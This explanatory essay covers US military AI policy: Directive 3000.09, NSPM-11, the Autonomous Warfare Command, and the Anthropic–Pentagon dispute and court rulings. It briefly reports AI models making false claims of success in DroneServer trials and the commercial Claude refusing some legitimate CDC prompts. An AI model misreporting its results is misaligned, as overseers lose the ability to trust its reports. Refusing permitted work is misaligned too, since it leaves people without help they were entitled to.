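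Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argue that the Pentagon should define an autonomous weapon by what the system does, whether it is a munition or the software that directs one. They write that people still tend to apply the category to drones and missiles, although targeting decisions increasingly happen in software. Their reading follows the directive's wording, which depends on the human's role, not the hardware.

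But they describe the new scope in two ways. Their proposed definition covers an agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would still exclude a model that only makes recommendations. They also write that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a model that summarizes intelligence reports, since a summary that omits a school can contribute to a death. The broader version would catch many more dangerous mistakes, but it might also send thousands of office tools to senior officials for review. A workable middle course would be to review any software that proposes targets, even when a person approves them.

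Rules of engagement, the orders governing when a military may use force, apply to commanders whatever software they use. A planning model has to receive the current rules with every task, and it may misinterpret them or omit a condition. Ordinary code can enforce the simplest rules, such as a ban on striking buildings on a protected list, if the list is correct.

The Pentagon's public statements sometimes describe more human control than the directive requires. According to a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department maintains in Directive 3000.09 that a human operator "has always been in ...". This may describe American practice, but the directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that need no further human intervention after activation.

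### An update that was due in September

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. As of early December there was no public sign of a new version, though the Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it.

The law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors a more modest update but observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

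The annual review makes sense for technology that changes so fast. It could tighten the rules as officials learn how the software fails, or loosen them under pressure to field more of it. The memorandum contains some support for tightening them. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, it calls for AI that people can steer and control, rigorous testing throughout, and commanders who remain responsible at every level.

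### The new Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots that a four-star officer would lead. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts it as the twelfth combatant command, the highest level of U.S. operational headquarters. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that it is meant to address a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology.

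Owen West, on leave as director of DIU, is chief executive of Project Agincourt, the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. In a memo of November 30, West and the project's chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, set a goal of initial operations by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They planned to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7.

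A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but West and Strasiser wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no legislation. The command could then start work before lawmakers had attached any conditions.

The milestones Vincent lists concern careers, purchasing powers and the commander's appointment, not testing or human control. The approved mission is mostly about building cheap unmanned forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", or destroying enemy weapons that cost more than one's own. A single headquarters could still help if it gathered failure reports from every service and made the next purchase depend on them. Bondar and Mande want any expansion of autonomy to be accompanied by systematic evaluation after missions. They had hoped that DAWG, the unit behind the orchestrator contest, would take on this work. The Pentagon had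 asked for roughly $54 billion for DAWG in fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the $225 million it started with.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

American defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

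Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

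In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, in the memorandum that called for an "AI-first" force, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

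The Venezuela raid that month worsened the dispute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about morality, legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the use.

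Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since they imply that the company is both dangerous and essential.

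Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began the following day.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

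### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. It won in California, where Judge Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in the law at issue there, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

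The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

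This case depended on a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as reading the law to cover "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought nearby words such as "sabotage" show that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a company openly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes.

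The judges also emphasized different facts about how language models work. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is in the Pentagon's systems. The deployed model doesn't change, Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, and the government and cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

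The appeals court considered future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes the model's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

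A commander has little reason to fear that Claude will stop working in the middle of an operation because Anthropic disapproves, but a planner who depends on Anthropic for next year's model has to consider what the company will train it to refuse. The same is true of every supplier that trains its own models. The Pentagon can partly protect itself by testing the new version and keeping the old one if the new one is worse, though this helps less under Hegseth's policy of putting the newest models into service within 30 days of release.

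On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

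For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on defense work. Even if Anthropic wins completely, it might not get its contracts back, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict government use. NSPM-11 does allow limited waivers, which *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connects with the National Security Agency's use of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity.

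### Terms the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, and OpenAI, Google and xAI all supplied models to GenAI.mil after it, so they have presumably accepted some form of the lawful-use clause. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. However, a group of OpenAI and Google employees did share those concerns and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacity.

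OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the ban. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Amodei had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his remark isn't neutral, but it is fair to ask what such a layer can do.

How well a supplier can enforce its limits depends largely on where the model runs. If the Pentagon sends requests to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier's software can check each one and block some. If the model runs on a classified network that the supplier can't see, any filter works only as long as the customer leaves it in place. Claude Gov is close to the second case. It has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

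A supplier has the least control over a model when it hands over the weights, as OpenAI did with the open models in the drone contest bids, because the partner can then retrain the model to remove its refusals. If a company keeps its best model in a data center, a drone that has lost its radio link can't use it. This may be a supplier's most effective limit on fully autonomous weapons, and it doesn't require anyone to monitor prompts.

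NSPM-11 requires a guarantee that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a ban on pulling the plug. The rule protects troops from losing a tool during a battle. It could also delay a vendor that finds a dangerous fault and wants to withdraw the model, unless officials approve the change within hours.

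### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, Congress makes the law, and courts and military lawyers apply it, but nobody elects the executives of an AI company. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war, a staff officer using models from four suppliers would have to follow four sets of rules, any of which could change when a contract came up for renewal. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had described a process in which the Pentagon would call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction, which would be impractical in combat.

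In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects to a company becoming essential to a mission while reserving control over lawful uses. Bondar and Mande reach a similar conclusion about orchestration software, which they compare to the nuclear arsenal. They want the military to own it so that a chief executive's decision can't affect it.

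This argument would be stronger if the clause had more law to refer to. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite and waive. "Any lawful use" therefore leaves much of the decision to the department that wants to use the model, and Congress mostly learns about it afterwards. The argument is also a much better reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier than to bar contractors from unrelated business with this one.

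Anthropic argues that present models aren't reliable enough to kill without a person making the decision. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how it conducts operations. The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic's argument, including the WARBENCH tests with contradictory reports and the false claims of success in the DroneServer trials. Even GovAI, which wants AI companies to help build military drones, considers the models' reliability unproven.

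An argument for the ban based on the models' unreliability should no longer apply once they are reliable enough. One possible compromise was to lift the ban when a model passed a test that both sides had agreed on. This might not have satisfied Anthropic, which also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The Pentagon also had a reason to refuse, because Anthropic would still have had a say in the decision.

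Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance AI makes possible, because software can combine scattered records that no staff could read. This objection has less to do with errors, since a more accurate model would make the problem worse. The natural remedy here is new legislation, and a contract term is at best a substitute until Congress acts.

GovAI is concerned that suppliers' restrictions will leave drone builders with Chinese open models, which could introduce vulnerabilities, or weaker American ones. A drone running a less reliable model could kill more civilians than one running a better model whose maker had agreed to help.

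GovAI's argument is serious for drones but weaker for command software. The Pentagon could replace Claude in a data center with models from OpenAI, Google or xAI, so losing one supplier would mean some loss of quality and a difficult transition. There may be no good American alternative for a model that has to run on board a drone. The argument also depends on armed forces fielding autonomous drones in any case. If a lack of good models would delay those drones, a company that declines to help may prevent more harm than it causes.

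### Which limits outsiders can check

These limits differ in what holds them in place, which matters more in an emergency than how strict they sound.

| Limit | Example | What holds it in place | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's model only translates orders in its drone contest bids | The design of the surrounding system | Little, unless someone publishes the design |
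| Approval step | A person approves each strike | Orders, training and enough time | The stated procedure, but not how carefully people follow it |
| Technical barrier | A geofence, or a model with no function for sending orders | Code | Published software such as DroneServer, but not classified systems |
| Contract | Anthropic's two restrictions | The supplier's right to sue or leave | The wording, if a party or a court releases it |
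| Military policy | Directive 3000.09 | The chain of command | The text, but not the reviews |
| Law | The law of war | Courts, Congress and investigators | The text, and some violations afterwards |

Technical barriers are the easiest limits to test and the hardest to ignore under time pressure, but they cover the fewest situations. Code can block a flight across a boundary but can't recognize an unjustified attack. Refusals that a company trains into its model apply more broadly but are less predictable. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's legitimate prompts, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix.

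The court record shows that a contract alone does little to limit how a model is used. Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an office had used the model for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a whistleblower, if at all. Pentagon officials still fought hard to remove the terms, perhaps because a written ban gives employees, courts and reporters a rule to cite.

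An auditor with a security clearance could check much more, although random sampling would not be enough. If the auditor read 300 randomly chosen sessions and found no forbidden use, the true share would very likely be below 1%. But 1% of two million weekly users is 20,000 people, and one surveillance program might need only a dozen. A list of the databases and weapons each model is connected to would be more useful. It would be short enough to check completely, and a model with no access to Americans' records can't search them, whatever its contract permits.
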